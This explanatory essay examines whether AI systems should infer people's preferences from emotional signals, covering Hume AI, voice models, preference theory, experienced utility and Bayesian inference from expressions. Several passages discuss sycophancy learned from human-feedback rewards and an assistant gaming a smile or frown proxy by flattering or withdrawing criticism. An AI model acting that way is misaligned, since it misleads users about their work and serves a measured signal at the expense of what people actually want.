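# Whether AI systems should infer and satisfy people's preferences from their emotional reactions

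## What counts as a preference and what counts as an emotional reaction

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with machines that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. These machines rely on outward signs such as the pitch of a voice, the movement of a face or the wording of a message. Some of the people who build them think a person ultimately prefers whatever makes her feel happier, more amused or more awed, so a system that followed her emotions as they happened could learn what she wants and give it to her. Critics answer that this view confuses several things that are all called preferences: what people say they want, what they show, what they feel, what they choose and what they later stand by. The dispute is over whether AI systems should infer preferences from emotional reactions at all, and whether they should then try to satisfy those preferences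 by causing more of the reactions that look good.

For years the question had little practical importance, because chatbots had only typed words to go on. Adding voice did not immediately change this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the first ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models, in which one turned speech into text, one wrote a reply and one read the reply aloud. Information could be lost between them, probably including tone, since a transcript has none. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, though dictation is closer to typing than to conversation.

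Other companies have built systems that respond more directly to mood. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* presents a model that responds to the user's tone, so the same words spoken differently can lead to different conversations. Wu and Ding (2026) report in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that a later Google model is better at adjusting its response when users express frustration or confusion. Hume AI, a company that specialises in emotion and voice, sells the measurement to developers as a separate service. Its *Expression Measurement API* scores live speech for 415 named expressions and live video of faces for 48, and sends each result as soon as it is ready. A system can now detect a user's irritation before she mentions it, so someone has to decide how the system should respond.

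### Five senses of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so someone who prefers harsh comments must prefer them to an alternative, such as gentle comments or none.

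That definition leaves open where an observer should look for the evaluation, and economists have changed their minds about it. Until about the end of the nineteenth century, they largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and that preferring X to Y just meant getting more pleasure from X. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states altogether, but most economists didn't take that step. Software that scores amusement from a laugh looks like it could be the instrument Pareto thought was missing, which may be part of why the older idea of preference as pleasure has become attractive again.

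Suppose a student with an exam coming up asks an AI assistant for harsh comments on a practice essay. The assistant tells her that the thesis is vague, the third paragraph repeats the second, and the conclusion does not follow. She frowns as she reads, and she feels stung. The next day she goes back to a gentler assistant she has used before. After the exam, she is glad of the harsh comments. Whether she preferred harsh comments to gentle ones depends on which of the five senses of "prefer" is meant.

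Her *reported preference* is what she says she wants when asked, which was harsh comments. A report is easy to collect and can include her reasons (the exam is soon, and flattery will not help). But she gave it before she knew what the comments would be like.

Her *expressed preference* is what her face, voice, body or wording shows for or against something, whether or not she means to show it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which people also "express" a preference by stating it. Her frown counts against the harsh comments. But a preference compares two things, and the frown is a reaction to only one, so to infer a preference from it, an observer has to know or guess how she would have looked while reading gentle comments on the same essay.

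Her *experienced preference* is for whatever feels better to her when she has it. She felt stung, and gentle comments would have felt better. Nobody else can observe this preference directly, but her frown and anything she says about it are evidence of it.

The student's *chosen preference* is what she picks or returns to when she can choose, which here was the gentler assistant. Economists call this revealed preference. James Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes what he takes to be the standard view in welfare economics, that people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it, so economists can measure welfare by observing choices. He suspects that ease of measurement is this view's only advantage. People sometimes act purely from duty, and then they do what they would, in a clear sense, rather not do. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman,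 Jill would prefer wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. It is just as natural to say that Jill preferred the water once she had weighed her promise. Fanciullo explains these two ways of talking by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some things genuinely attract us, while others we are merely disposed to do, as when someone who loathes the dentist goes anyway. Hausman rejects attempts to define preferences by choices. The student's return to the gentler assistant is ambiguous in the same way as Jill's choice, since it may show what attracts her or only what she could face that day.

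The last is her *endorsed preference*, which is what she stands by after reflection and with the relevant facts. Once the exam is over, she prefers to have had the harsh comments. This is close to what economists call a latent preference, which is what a person would choose if she were perfectly rational. Fanciullo raises two difficulties for latent preferences. Real people are far from perfectly rational, so it is unclear how anyone could find out what their latent preferences are. And a person's perfectly rational self might have such different interests that satisfying them would leave the actual person indifferent or upset. Endorsement as defined here requires less, because the judge is the student herself rather than an idealised version of her. Its practical drawback is that nothing an assistant can observe while she is reading the comments will settle what she will think of them after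 the exam.

The student's purpose in asking for harsh comments also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. The student wanted harsh comments because they would improve her essay. If an assistant recorded only that she likes harshness, and was then rude about her holiday plans, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion from an honest report.

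The five meanings often coincide, and then it hardly matters which one a system uses. For example, someone might ask for a joke, laugh, enjoy it, ask for another and be pleased that evening to have heard it.

### Feelings, signs of feelings, and what a system is for

"Emotion", like "preference", is hard to define. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* sorts theories of emotion into three broad groups, which treat emotions mainly as feelings, as signals that evaluate a situation, or as drives that move people to act. The student's reaction includes all three, since she feels a sting, takes the comments as a bad verdict on her work and has an urge to close the window. The paper also notes that computer scientists understand emotion largely through measurable bodily signals.

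A *felt state* is what an experience is like for the person having it, such as happiness, amusement, awe, boredom or the student's sting. An *emotional signal* is a measurable sign that someone takes to indicate a felt state, such as a tone of voice, a facial movement like the student's frown, a choice of words or a brain response. An *emotional reaction* is the felt response together with any outward signs that accompany it.

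Companies that sell the measurements make the same distinction in their documentation. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for a version of the service that closed in June 2026, explains that the company trained its models on people's ratings of how intense an expression looked or sounded. A high score for "amusement" therefore meant that an average observer would probably use that word for the expression. The scores, the company wrote, were "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". It pointed out that the scores for a person's face and voice often differed at the same moment, so the labels could not always match experience. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* warn developers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression.

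Marketing can overstate what software infers from a face. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* gives the example of Affectiva, which claimed to tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel" from video of a face alone. According to Affectiva's documentation, the software imitated what outside observers, who also didn't know the context, would say the face was showing. Getting from the student's frown to her preferences therefore takes three inferences: from the movement to the label an observer would give it, from the label to what she feels, and from what she feels to what she wants.

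The EU AI Act distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it. Under Recital 18, software that only detects a smile, a frown or a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition. It does count if the detected expression is used to identify or infer an emotion, such as amusement or satisfaction. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical and safety uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* covers this prohibition. A school that supplied the student's assistant would therefore have to know whether its camera software was only detecting her expressions or also inferring emotions from them.

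A system can treat an emotional reaction as a *target*, which is what it is meant to bring about, or as *evidence* of how well it is meeting some other target. Suppose a student frowns at an AI assistant's comment on her essay. If the target is a better essay, the frown is ambiguous evidence, because she may need the comment explained or may have understood it perfectly. If the target is fewer frowns, the assistant can meet it by explaining the comment, but also by withdrawing it or praising the essay. When designers cannot measure a target directly, they substitute something they can measure, called a *proxy*. OpenAI's tests of GPT‑Live had people compare conversations of five to ten minutes for pleasantness and flow, among other things. Conversations of that length can show whether the system is pleasant to talk to, but are too short to show whether someone comes to rely on it too heavily,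 and OpenAI has set up separate, longer-term monitoring for emotional reliance.

Targets and proxies matter so much because of how these systems learn. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system to make a number, the *reward*, as large as possible. For a chatbot, the reward usually comes from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they think is better. A second model learns from a large collection of these marks to predict which answer raters would favour. Its prediction serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The chatbot has access only to this number, not to what the raters wanted, so any habit in their marking can end up in the chatbot. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the company Nuance Labs' announcement of an AI character it presents as less agreeable than most, attributes the agreeableness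 of other systems to this process, on the grounds that the preference data reward answers that agree with the person asking. Researchers call this habit *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than is warranted.

The number used in the method could come from a smile or a sigh instead of a rater's mark. Hume AI's FAQ recommended two ways of using such a signal. A developer could turn the scores into a sentence, such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated", and add it to a language model's instructions, where the model can use it as evidence. A developer could also use expressions to train the model itself. The company's example was an AI tutor fine-tuned on the measures of expression that predict students' performance and well-being. Expression is then a proxy for the actual targets, performance and well-being, so the tutor's quality is limited by how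 well expression predicts them.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the case for satisfying preferences by way of emotional reactions comes out as follows.

1. What people ultimately prefer is to be in certain felt states, such as happiness, amusement or awe.
2. Emotional signals reveal those states.
3. Signals read in real time track the states better than questions or choices do.
4. So a system that raises the signals satisfies people's preferences.

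In Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, Hume AI co-founder Alan Cowen says that "your preference is whatever is going to make you happier", more awed or more amused, which is close to step 1. A guiding principle of Hume AI is that algorithms should follow our emotions to serve our preferences. The four-step version is tidier than anything Cowen or the company has put forward, and it commits anyone who accepts it to more than they have claimed.

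The word "ultimately" is important in step 1 because it lets a defender accept that the student wants harsh comments. He can say that she wants them for the relief or pride that a good mark will bring, so her wish for criticism was really a wish for a later feeling. Whether he is right depends on whether people want feelings or the things that cause them, and we can't find that out with a camera. Someone can reject step 1 and still accept steps 2 and 3. They would think that a frown is a good guide to how the student feels, and that how she feels is one clue among others to what she wants.

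Step 2 is a factual claim about bodies and minds, and testing it means checking whether faces and voices show what people feel. Step 3 makes a comparison, so it needs evidence on how closely feelings in the moment match what people report, remember and choose. If the student's sting, her request and her return to the gentler assistant suggest different preferences, a defender of step 3 has to explain why the sting should count for more than the other two.

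In step 4, the system goes from using emotional signals as evidence to trying to increase them. Someone who accepts the first three steps can still doubt this one, because a signal that tracks a feeling may stop tracking it once a system tries to increase the signal. One test is what happens to people who spend weeks with a chatbot designed to be warm, since people may like an experience more or less than their desire to return to it suggests. The other is how learning systems behave when they are rewarded for making a person feel good.

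## The view that satisfying people means producing good feelings

Alan Cowen came to this view through his criticism of social media. He has a PhD in psychology, worked at Google for several years, and advised social media companies in the early days of their recommendation algorithms. In *Empathy in AI*, a 2023 podcast interview with Brett, he said that an algorithm whose only objective is to keep people in an app can succeed by making the app better, but also by showing them clickbait or feeding their addictions. The objective doesn't distinguish between these methods because nothing in it represents what people like or dislike. Cowen founded Hume AI in 2021 to supply that information.

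In an April 2024 interview with Every, he defined a preference as whatever will make a person happier, more awed or more amused. If this definition is right, giving people those feelings is the same as satisfying their preferences. He also said in the interview that understanding emotional reactions is "really key to learning how to satisfy people's preferences". That is a weaker claim, and someone who thinks people want things besides feelings could still agree with it.

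### What Cowen proposes to build

Cowen described the work to Brett as measuring, understanding and improving how technology affects emotion. The measurements cover laughs, sighs, facial expressions, wording and the tune and rhythm of speech. Understanding means linking those measurements, in a given setting, to something the developer cares about, such as what users say they feel, their mental health or whether a customer is genuinely satisfied. To improve a product, a developer can give two groups of users different versions and compare how the users sound and look. Cowen added that a developer can also train a chatbot directly to elicit more signs of satisfaction and fewer of frustration and confusion.

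In a demonstration in Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, a caller says "I've been on hold for twenty minutes." The software scores the voice at 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest. Suppose the agent could either apologise and answer the question or read out a script about how much the company values the call. A model trained on thousands of earlier calls could predict how the caller would sound after each reply, and the agent would choose the reply with the better prediction. The model would then correct its prediction using the caller's actual voice, and training would gradually favour replies that leave callers sounding happier. Cowen told Every that the AI's core task is to work out "What bits can I flip to make you happier?"

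Cowen presents this as an advance on training from human feedback, which he told Brett had worked better than he would have predicted. He thinks the weakness of human feedback is that one group of raters judges replies in a narrow range of contexts, and their judgements don't carry over to everyone else. A system that adapts to each user can't rely on explicit ratings alone, so it also has to learn from how people express their emotions. Cowen also wants AI to put human wellbeing first and to be able to override any other objective it finds in conflict with that. Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that machines should learn to value human happiness, though he had no commercial service for detecting it in people's voices.

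Contrary Research, an investor's research site, reports that Hume AI uses a technique called "reinforcement learning from human expression" in its own models. The site says the technique refines a model's output towards the qualities people prefer in a human voice. This is much narrower than training a system to make its users happy.

### Wellbeing and engagement

Cowen opposes using these methods to hold people's attention. He told Every that AI characters should serve a person's health and wellbeing rather than engagement, because a character optimised for engagement can manipulate people into feeling sympathy for it. Hume AI's terms of use required customers to follow ethical guidelines from the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit associated with the company.

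Cowen's definition of preference leaves some room for this limit. Engagement is a behaviour, and people can keep scrolling while bored or miserable, so someone who cares only about feelings has a good reason to object to an app that maximises time spent. A harder case is a lonely man who talks to a character he adores for four hours every evening and enjoys all of it. By Cowen's definition, he seems to be getting what he prefers. Cowen could answer that the man will be lonelier next year. The limit would then depend on a forecast of the man's later feelings, and the definition would survive if it covered feelings over years and not just this evening. Cowen could instead answer that manipulating someone is wrong however pleasant it is, but then something besides good feelings matters.

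His other measures could support either answer. He told Brett that he would also track educational outcomes, suicide rates and mortality, which he called indirect measures of how technology affects people's lives in the long term. A strict hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can accept all three, since people who die early lose the good years they would have had. But if an education is worth having even when it makes nobody happier, a person's good can't consist only of happiness, awe and amusement. These measures also arrive late. An exam result takes months, while a laugh registers in a second, so AI systems will be trained mostly on laughs unless designers limit their influence.

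### Google DeepMind and Hume AI since January 2026

On 22 January 2026 Wired reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed a licensing agreement with Hume AI and would hire Cowen and several of its top engineers. According to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, they would help build voice and emotion technology into Google's most advanced models. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) compares the deal to Google's $2.4 billion arrangement with the coding startup Windsurf, in which Google also hired a chief executive and key researchers without a conventional takeover. Hume AI, which had raised $74 million, stayed independent under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger. One of its investors expected it to take in $100 million during the year.

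Since then Hume AI has concentrated on helping other companies build and test voice systems. In March it released its first open-source speech model, TADA, as TestingCatalog reported. In July it announced a benchmark for voice AI, which Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes as based on more than a million human ratings. The company also sells ratings through its *Human Feedback API*, which lets developers have people listen to a clip and answer questions such as how natural the voice sounds. Cowen thought explicit ratings like these were insufficient evidence on their own.

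Hume AI keeps its founding principle about emotions and preferences on its website but now describes its business as "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". Its customers can still buy live expression scores to guide a voice agent, but they decide what the agent should try to achieve.

### From Bentham to a formula

The company takes its name from the philosopher David Hume, whom it credits with arguing in 1739 that emotions drive choice and wellbeing. Cowen's definition of preference is closer to Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism. In 1789 Bentham called pleasure and pain our "sovereign masters" and said they show us what we ought to do and determine what we will do. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" in his sense, to mean the pleasure or pain that something brings. In 1881 one of them, Francis Edgeworth, imagined a machine that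 would continually plot a person's level of pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve between two times would be the person's quantity of happiness over that period.

Economists later used "utility" to mean the weight an outcome has in people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility and argue for bringing back the older idea, which they call experienced utility. Decision utility corresponds to chosen preference, and experienced utility to experienced preference. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the two toasters were equally good for him, but anyone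 who heard him gasp would know that one was worse.

They start with moment utility, which they call "instant utility" and which is how good or bad an experience feels at a single moment. They argue that it can be measured even though it is private. Loudness and warmth are private too, yet researchers measure them routinely, because different people's reports rise with the physical stimulus in similar ways. The same is true of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. The scale also has a natural zero, where the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

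Since experiences last longer than a moment, Kahneman and colleagues add the moments up:

total utility = the sum of (moment utility × time spent at that level)

When the feeling changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral, U = ∫ u(t) dt, which is the area under Edgeworth's curve.

Suppose the student who asked for harsh comments on her essay rates her feelings from −10 to +10. Suppose also that harsh and gentle comments would make her feel differently only during the ten minutes she spends reading them and the hour after her exam.

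| | Reading the comments (10 minutes) | After the exam (60 minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh comments | −4 × 10 = −40 | +2 × 60 = +120 | +80 |
| Gentle comments | +3 × 10 = +30 | −1 × 60 = −60 | −30 |

The harsh comments come out ahead by 110 points. A system that stopped measuring when she closed the window would have put the gentle ones ahead by 70. So people who hold this view don't have to favour flattery, but they must count feelings that come long after the conversation, when the assistant may no longer be measuring them.

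### When adding up is justified

Kahneman and colleagues proved which assumptions the adding up depends on. Apart from technical conditions, there are three:

1. Adding a neutral stretch of time, in which the person feels neither good nor bad, does not change the total.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

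Anyone who accepts all three has to rank experiences by the integral ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v is a function that may rescale the raw ratings u(t) but keeps zero at zero and never reverses the order of two feelings. A rating of −4 can therefore be far more than twice as bad as a rating of −2. Suppose the student's −4 counts as −16, while her other ratings count at face value. The harsh comments then total −160 + 120 = −40, which is worse than the gentle comments' total of −30.

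Adding up the raw ratings requires replacing the third assumption with a stronger one. If two experiences both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking must not change. In effect, a one-point step must represent the same amount of feeling everywhere on the scale. Scores that reflect how likely a listener is to call a voice "amused" are not guaranteed to meet this condition, so a developer who adds them up is assuming something nobody has shown.

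Kahneman and colleagues apply the third assumption to feelings rather than activities. This is their reply to the objection that whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. After a morning of tennis, the walk feels worse, so its score is already lower. This favours reading emotions as they happen. A stored note that the student likes compliments would not show that the tenth compliment of the day pleased her less than the first, but her voice might.

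*Back to Kahneman* (2024) questions whether life comes in slices that can be added in this way. A slice's scores have to capture everything relevant about how it felt, and the slice has to be independent of any others it might be combined with. Slices that meet both conditions may be hard to find. The student's hour after the exam could be a difficult case, because her relief is about the comments, the essay and weeks of work.

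Kahneman and colleagues are also more cautious than Bentham, and do not endorse his view that pleasure and pain govern human action. Their formula applies where someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that how an experience feels is a relevant standard for evaluating it. They think this standard is relevant to some human outcomes but not all. In defining preference, Cowen treats it as relevant to all outcomes, so he can borrow their formula but would need another argument for his definition.

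### The case for reading feelings as they happen

Even someone who accepts this view only for some purposes, such as choosing music or making a phone call less tedious, has good reasons to want live signals of how people feel. One is that people are often wrong about what they will enjoy. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people could not predict how much they would like an ice cream, a low-fat yogurt or some music after eating or hearing it repeatedly for a week. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy, perhaps because they picture the accident or the win rather than the years that follow.

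Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, blame such mistakes partly on a "focusing illusion", in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They suggest that measuring experience as it happens might avoid these errors. Memory is also unreliable, since people tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its end. Someone who asks an assistant to play her favourite song all afternoon is predicting that she will enjoy it, and her sigh at the eighth repeat is better evidence of whether she does.

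Live signals have also become easier to collect. In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues expected researchers to keep using retrospective questions because they were much easier to collect than real-time measures. Participants in real-time studies had to work a sliding knob throughout a film, or carry a beeper that prompted them to record how they felt. A voice assistant already receives the user's voice, so questions now take more effort than live signals. Each question interrupts the user, who may not answer. It may even be possible to do without self-reports. In one hospital study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy, and a summary of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. But the observer was a person, and discomfort during a colonoscopy is easier to detect than mild boredom in a voice.

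Because the signals are continuous, they can show where a conversation went wrong. A thumbs-down at the end of a ten-minute call applies to the whole call. Hume AI's earlier service could score speech word by word, so a developer could find the sentence after which a caller began to sound frustrated. An agent that gets the score during the call can still respond to the frustration before the call ends. The formula also requires a level of feeling for every moment, which a single rating at the end can't provide.

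Emotions also come in more kinds than a thumbs up or thumbs down can distinguish. Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* cites research in which American listeners distinguished at least 24 meanings in brief sounds such as laughs, sighs and gasps. A choice between thumbs up and thumbs down carries at most one bit of information. One of 24 equally common sounds would carry log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, if listeners never confused them. The real figure is lower, because some sounds are much more common than others and listeners make mistakes. The extra detail is still useful, since a thumbs down doesn't show whether a user is confused and needs an explanation or is bored and needs the assistant to move on.

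This variety complicates combining Cowen's programme with Bentham's arithmetic. The formula needs a single scale from bad to good, and Hume AI considers it reductive to describe emotion only by how pleasant and how arousing it is. Yet training a system by reinforcement requires a single reward. If one film would leave a viewer awed and another would leave her amused, someone has to decide how to weigh awe against amusement, and her voice doesn't show how to do that. A developer could find out by asking her or by seeing which film she picks, but would then be relying on the reports and choices that live signals were supposed to improve on.

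## The view that emotional reactions are evidence of what people want

On a more modest view than Cowen's, a smile or a wince helps a system work out what someone wants, but the system should not aim to produce particular reactions. A developer who can't say how much amusement is worth a given amount of awe could adopt this view and stop trying to maximise either. A waiter who sees a customer wince at the fish has a reason to ask whether something is wrong with it, but he would misunderstand his job if he told her a joke to stop her wincing.

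This view requires only that people react somewhat differently to things they want and things they don't, and that a system can detect the difference. Emotional reactions can then be useful evidence even if they are no better than questions and choices, and even if felt states aren't what people ultimately want.

The modest view also works better for the student who frowned at harsh comments on her essay. On this view, the assistant has to explain the frown rather than try to prevent it. She may dislike blunt criticism, or she may have badly wanted a good essay, thought she had written one, and just learned otherwise. In the second case, the frown shows how much she cares about the essay she asked for help with. She would frown either way, so the assistant should ask her which it is, or wait to see whether she starts revising.

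### Working backwards from a reaction

Psychologists have a fairly precise account of this reasoning because people use it on each other all the time. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes an everyday theory of emotion that most people seem to hold, in which an emotion depends on what happened, what the person expected and what she wanted. For example, Bob hears that Sally got a glowing performance review. He knows she wants a promotion, so he predicts that she is happy. If he thinks she wasn't expecting the review, he also predicts that she is surprised. Psychologists call Sally's evaluation of an event against her goals and expectations an appraisal.

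The same theory can be used in reverse, to infer what someone wanted and expected from how they react. Someone who unwraps a gift and looks surprised and happy probably wanted it and probably didn't expect it. Researchers call this inference reverse appraisal, and an AI system would have to make it too.

What a reaction shows about someone's wants depends heavily on what they expected. Ong and his co-authors had people judge how a gambler would feel after a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Their judgements depended on both the amount won and how it compared with the gamble's average payoff. Participants thought that falling short of the average would hurt more than beating it would please, and that narrowly missing a bigger prize would make the gambler feel worse. So a man who wins £20 on a gamble worth £50 on average may well look disappointed, and an observer who didn't know the odds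 could wrongly conclude that he doesn't want money.

Ong and colleagues write the backward inference as a formula. Let *o* be the outcome, *x* the expression that the observer sees, *b* the person's beliefs, *d* her desires and *e* the emotion, which nobody else can see. Then

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o)

The left side is the probability the observer wants to find, that of a set of beliefs and desires given the expression and the outcome. On the right, P(e | b, d, o) is how likely someone with those beliefs and desires is to feel emotion *e* after that outcome, and P(x | e) is how likely that emotion is to produce that expression. The observer multiplies the two, adds up the results over every emotion the person might be feeling, and multiplies the sum by P(b, d), which is how plausible those beliefs and desires were before the observer saw the expression. The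 symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the answers to add up to 1.

This calculation estimates a person's beliefs and desires together. A system can't infer what someone wants from their facial expression without making some assumption, if only by default, about what they expected.

### What a smile is worth

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. A home assistant with a camera puts on a jazz album. It has no idea whether the woman in the room wants to hear it, so it starts at 50%. Suppose she smiles 60% of the time when it plays something she wants and 30% of the time when it plays something she doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she wants the album, once she has smiled:

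P(wants | smile) = P(smile | wants) × P(wants) / [P(smile | wants) × P(wants) + P(smile | doesn't) × P(doesn't)]

= 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

Suppose the assistant plays this album every Friday, so she was expecting it. People smile less at things they expect, so she smiles at music she wants 35% of the time, down from 60%. Or suppose the friend who gave her the album is sitting next to her, and out of politeness she smiles at music she doesn't want 60% of the time, up from 30%.

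| | Smiles if she wants it | Smiles if she doesn't | Chance she wants it after a smile | Chance she wants it after no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, unexpected album | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Alone, expected album | 35% | 30% | 54% | 48% |
| With the friend who gave it | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

When the friend is there, her smile is no evidence of whether she wants the album. The last column matters just as much for a system that watches people every day. A straight face is moderate evidence that she doesn't want the album if it surprised her, but almost no evidence if she expected it. An assistant that ignored her expectations would see her stop smiling at a Friday habit she still enjoys, and would put the chance that she wants it at 36% instead of the correct 48%.

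The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio between the two smile rates. At 60% to 30%, a smile doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. A second smile would double them again to 4:1, or 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. If she is smiling at something on her phone, the smiles share a cause, and ten provide no more evidence than one.

The ratio also explains why people who hold the modest view don't want a system to pursue smiles, since doing so can make smiles poor evidence of what someone wants. Suppose the assistant learns to tell a joke before each album, and this raises her smile rates to 80% for albums she wants and 75% for albums she doesn't. She smiles far more than before, but a smile now raises the probability that she wants the album only from 50% to 52%.

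### How well people do it

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people can infer what a stranger believed and wanted from her emotional reaction. In their story, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Then she finds out which plane he was on. The researchers blended photographs so that her expression was positive if she got what she wanted and negative if she didn't, with surprise mixed in if her belief was wrong. Participants saw the outcome and her face, and rated each combination of belief and desire.

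Participants worked out what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but they identified the right combination of belief and desire in only two. The surprise on her face should have revealed what she believed, but it didn't help them much. When they could also see her face as she waited for the news, they rated the right combination highest in all eight versions. Someone who looks happy at what she expects and then sad at what she finds must have expected the wrong thing. This favours systems that read emotions continuously, because a single reading taken after the event leaves out what the person expected.

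Participants sometimes couldn't recover Grace's beliefs even from two facial expressions. In another version, Grace causes the outcome herself by putting white powder in a colleague's coffee, and participants failed again when this action made little sense given what she was supposed to want and believe. People seem to infer desires alone easily. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) found that five-year-olds could tell what a character wanted when her expression stayed positive or stayed negative, though they didn't consistently recover what she believed.

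Wu and colleagues tested whether the adults were reasoning as Bayes' rule prescribes. They asked separate groups how plausible each combination was at the outset and how likely each face was given each combination, then multiplied the answers. The results correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or higher in every experiment.

Some wants are less obvious than the wish to stay alive. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers learned what the players had done and predicted how strongly each would feel 20 emotions, including relief, guilt and envy. The researchers built a model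 that infers from a player's choice how much he cares about money, fairness and his reputation, and then works out how he would evaluate the result.

A version of the model that included only money could not reproduce the observers' predictions, which drew on fairness and reputation for nearly every emotion. The model predicts feelings from wants, but any system that infers wants from feelings would need to consider the same range of wants. Suppose a player steals the whole pot and looks miserable. A system that could consider only money would have to conclude that he didn't care about it, when concern for his reputation would be a better explanation.

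All these results concern agreement between a model and human observers. Houlihan and colleagues say plainly that they were not testing whether observers were right about what players felt, and nobody ever felt Grace's emotions, since the researchers assembled her face from other photographs. People may also be less thorough than the formulas suggest. The title of one study that used Ong's method of combining cues reports that *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*. So there is good evidence that people reason backwards from reactions in a roughly Bayesian way, and much less evidence here about how often they are right. (Whether faces and voices show what people feel is a large dispute of its own.)

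### Machines that learned from reactions

Meanwhile, engineers had started building systems that used people's emotional reactions, and they could measure success directly because the systems had tasks to complete. The work before 2025 was small in scale.

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) used a task based on prosthetic arms. A simulated hand had to choose a grip for an object and then move forward to grasp it, and the right grip was whichever one the user preferred. The user could object by pressing a button, which gave the system a 5-point penalty and sent the hand back to the start. One version of the system received the current grip and object as input. The other received only the positions of 23 points on the user's face, around the eyebrows and mouth, and had to learn from the button presses which expressions tended to come before a penalty.

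In the hardest test, where every object was new, the version that couldn't see the user's face needed an average of 623.6 button presses over 15 grasps. The version that could see it needed 137.4, or 78% fewer, because it had learned to cycle through the grips until the user gave what the researchers call a "go ahead" expression. It lost points only when the user pressed the button and gained none for a smile. The face was useful because it predicted button presses.

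The result is still fragile. All the data came from one well-trained user. The user didn't know which version was running, but the researchers had asked for as much expressiveness as possible. When there were only two grips to choose from, the version that didn't read the user's face did better. The face-reading version never learned which grip suited which object, because it couldn't see the grip or the object, so it would need someone watching and reacting with facial expressions for as long as it was in use.

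A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* by Li, Hung and Whiteson, tested whether ordinary people's faces carry the same information. In it, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, taught a program to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors used TAMER, a method in which a person watches the program play and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. People using such methods press often at first and then much less, so researchers would like programs to learn from faces, which people keep moving without effort.

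Cameras recorded the visitors while they trained Mario. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would also count as feedback, though only the keys did. Some saw a leaderboard comparing them with the family or friends they had come with, some got both treatments and some got neither. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports how well a neural network could guess which key a person had pressed, using two seconds of video around each press. The team always tested the network on people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

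| What the visitors experienced | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 66% |
| Told their faces would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

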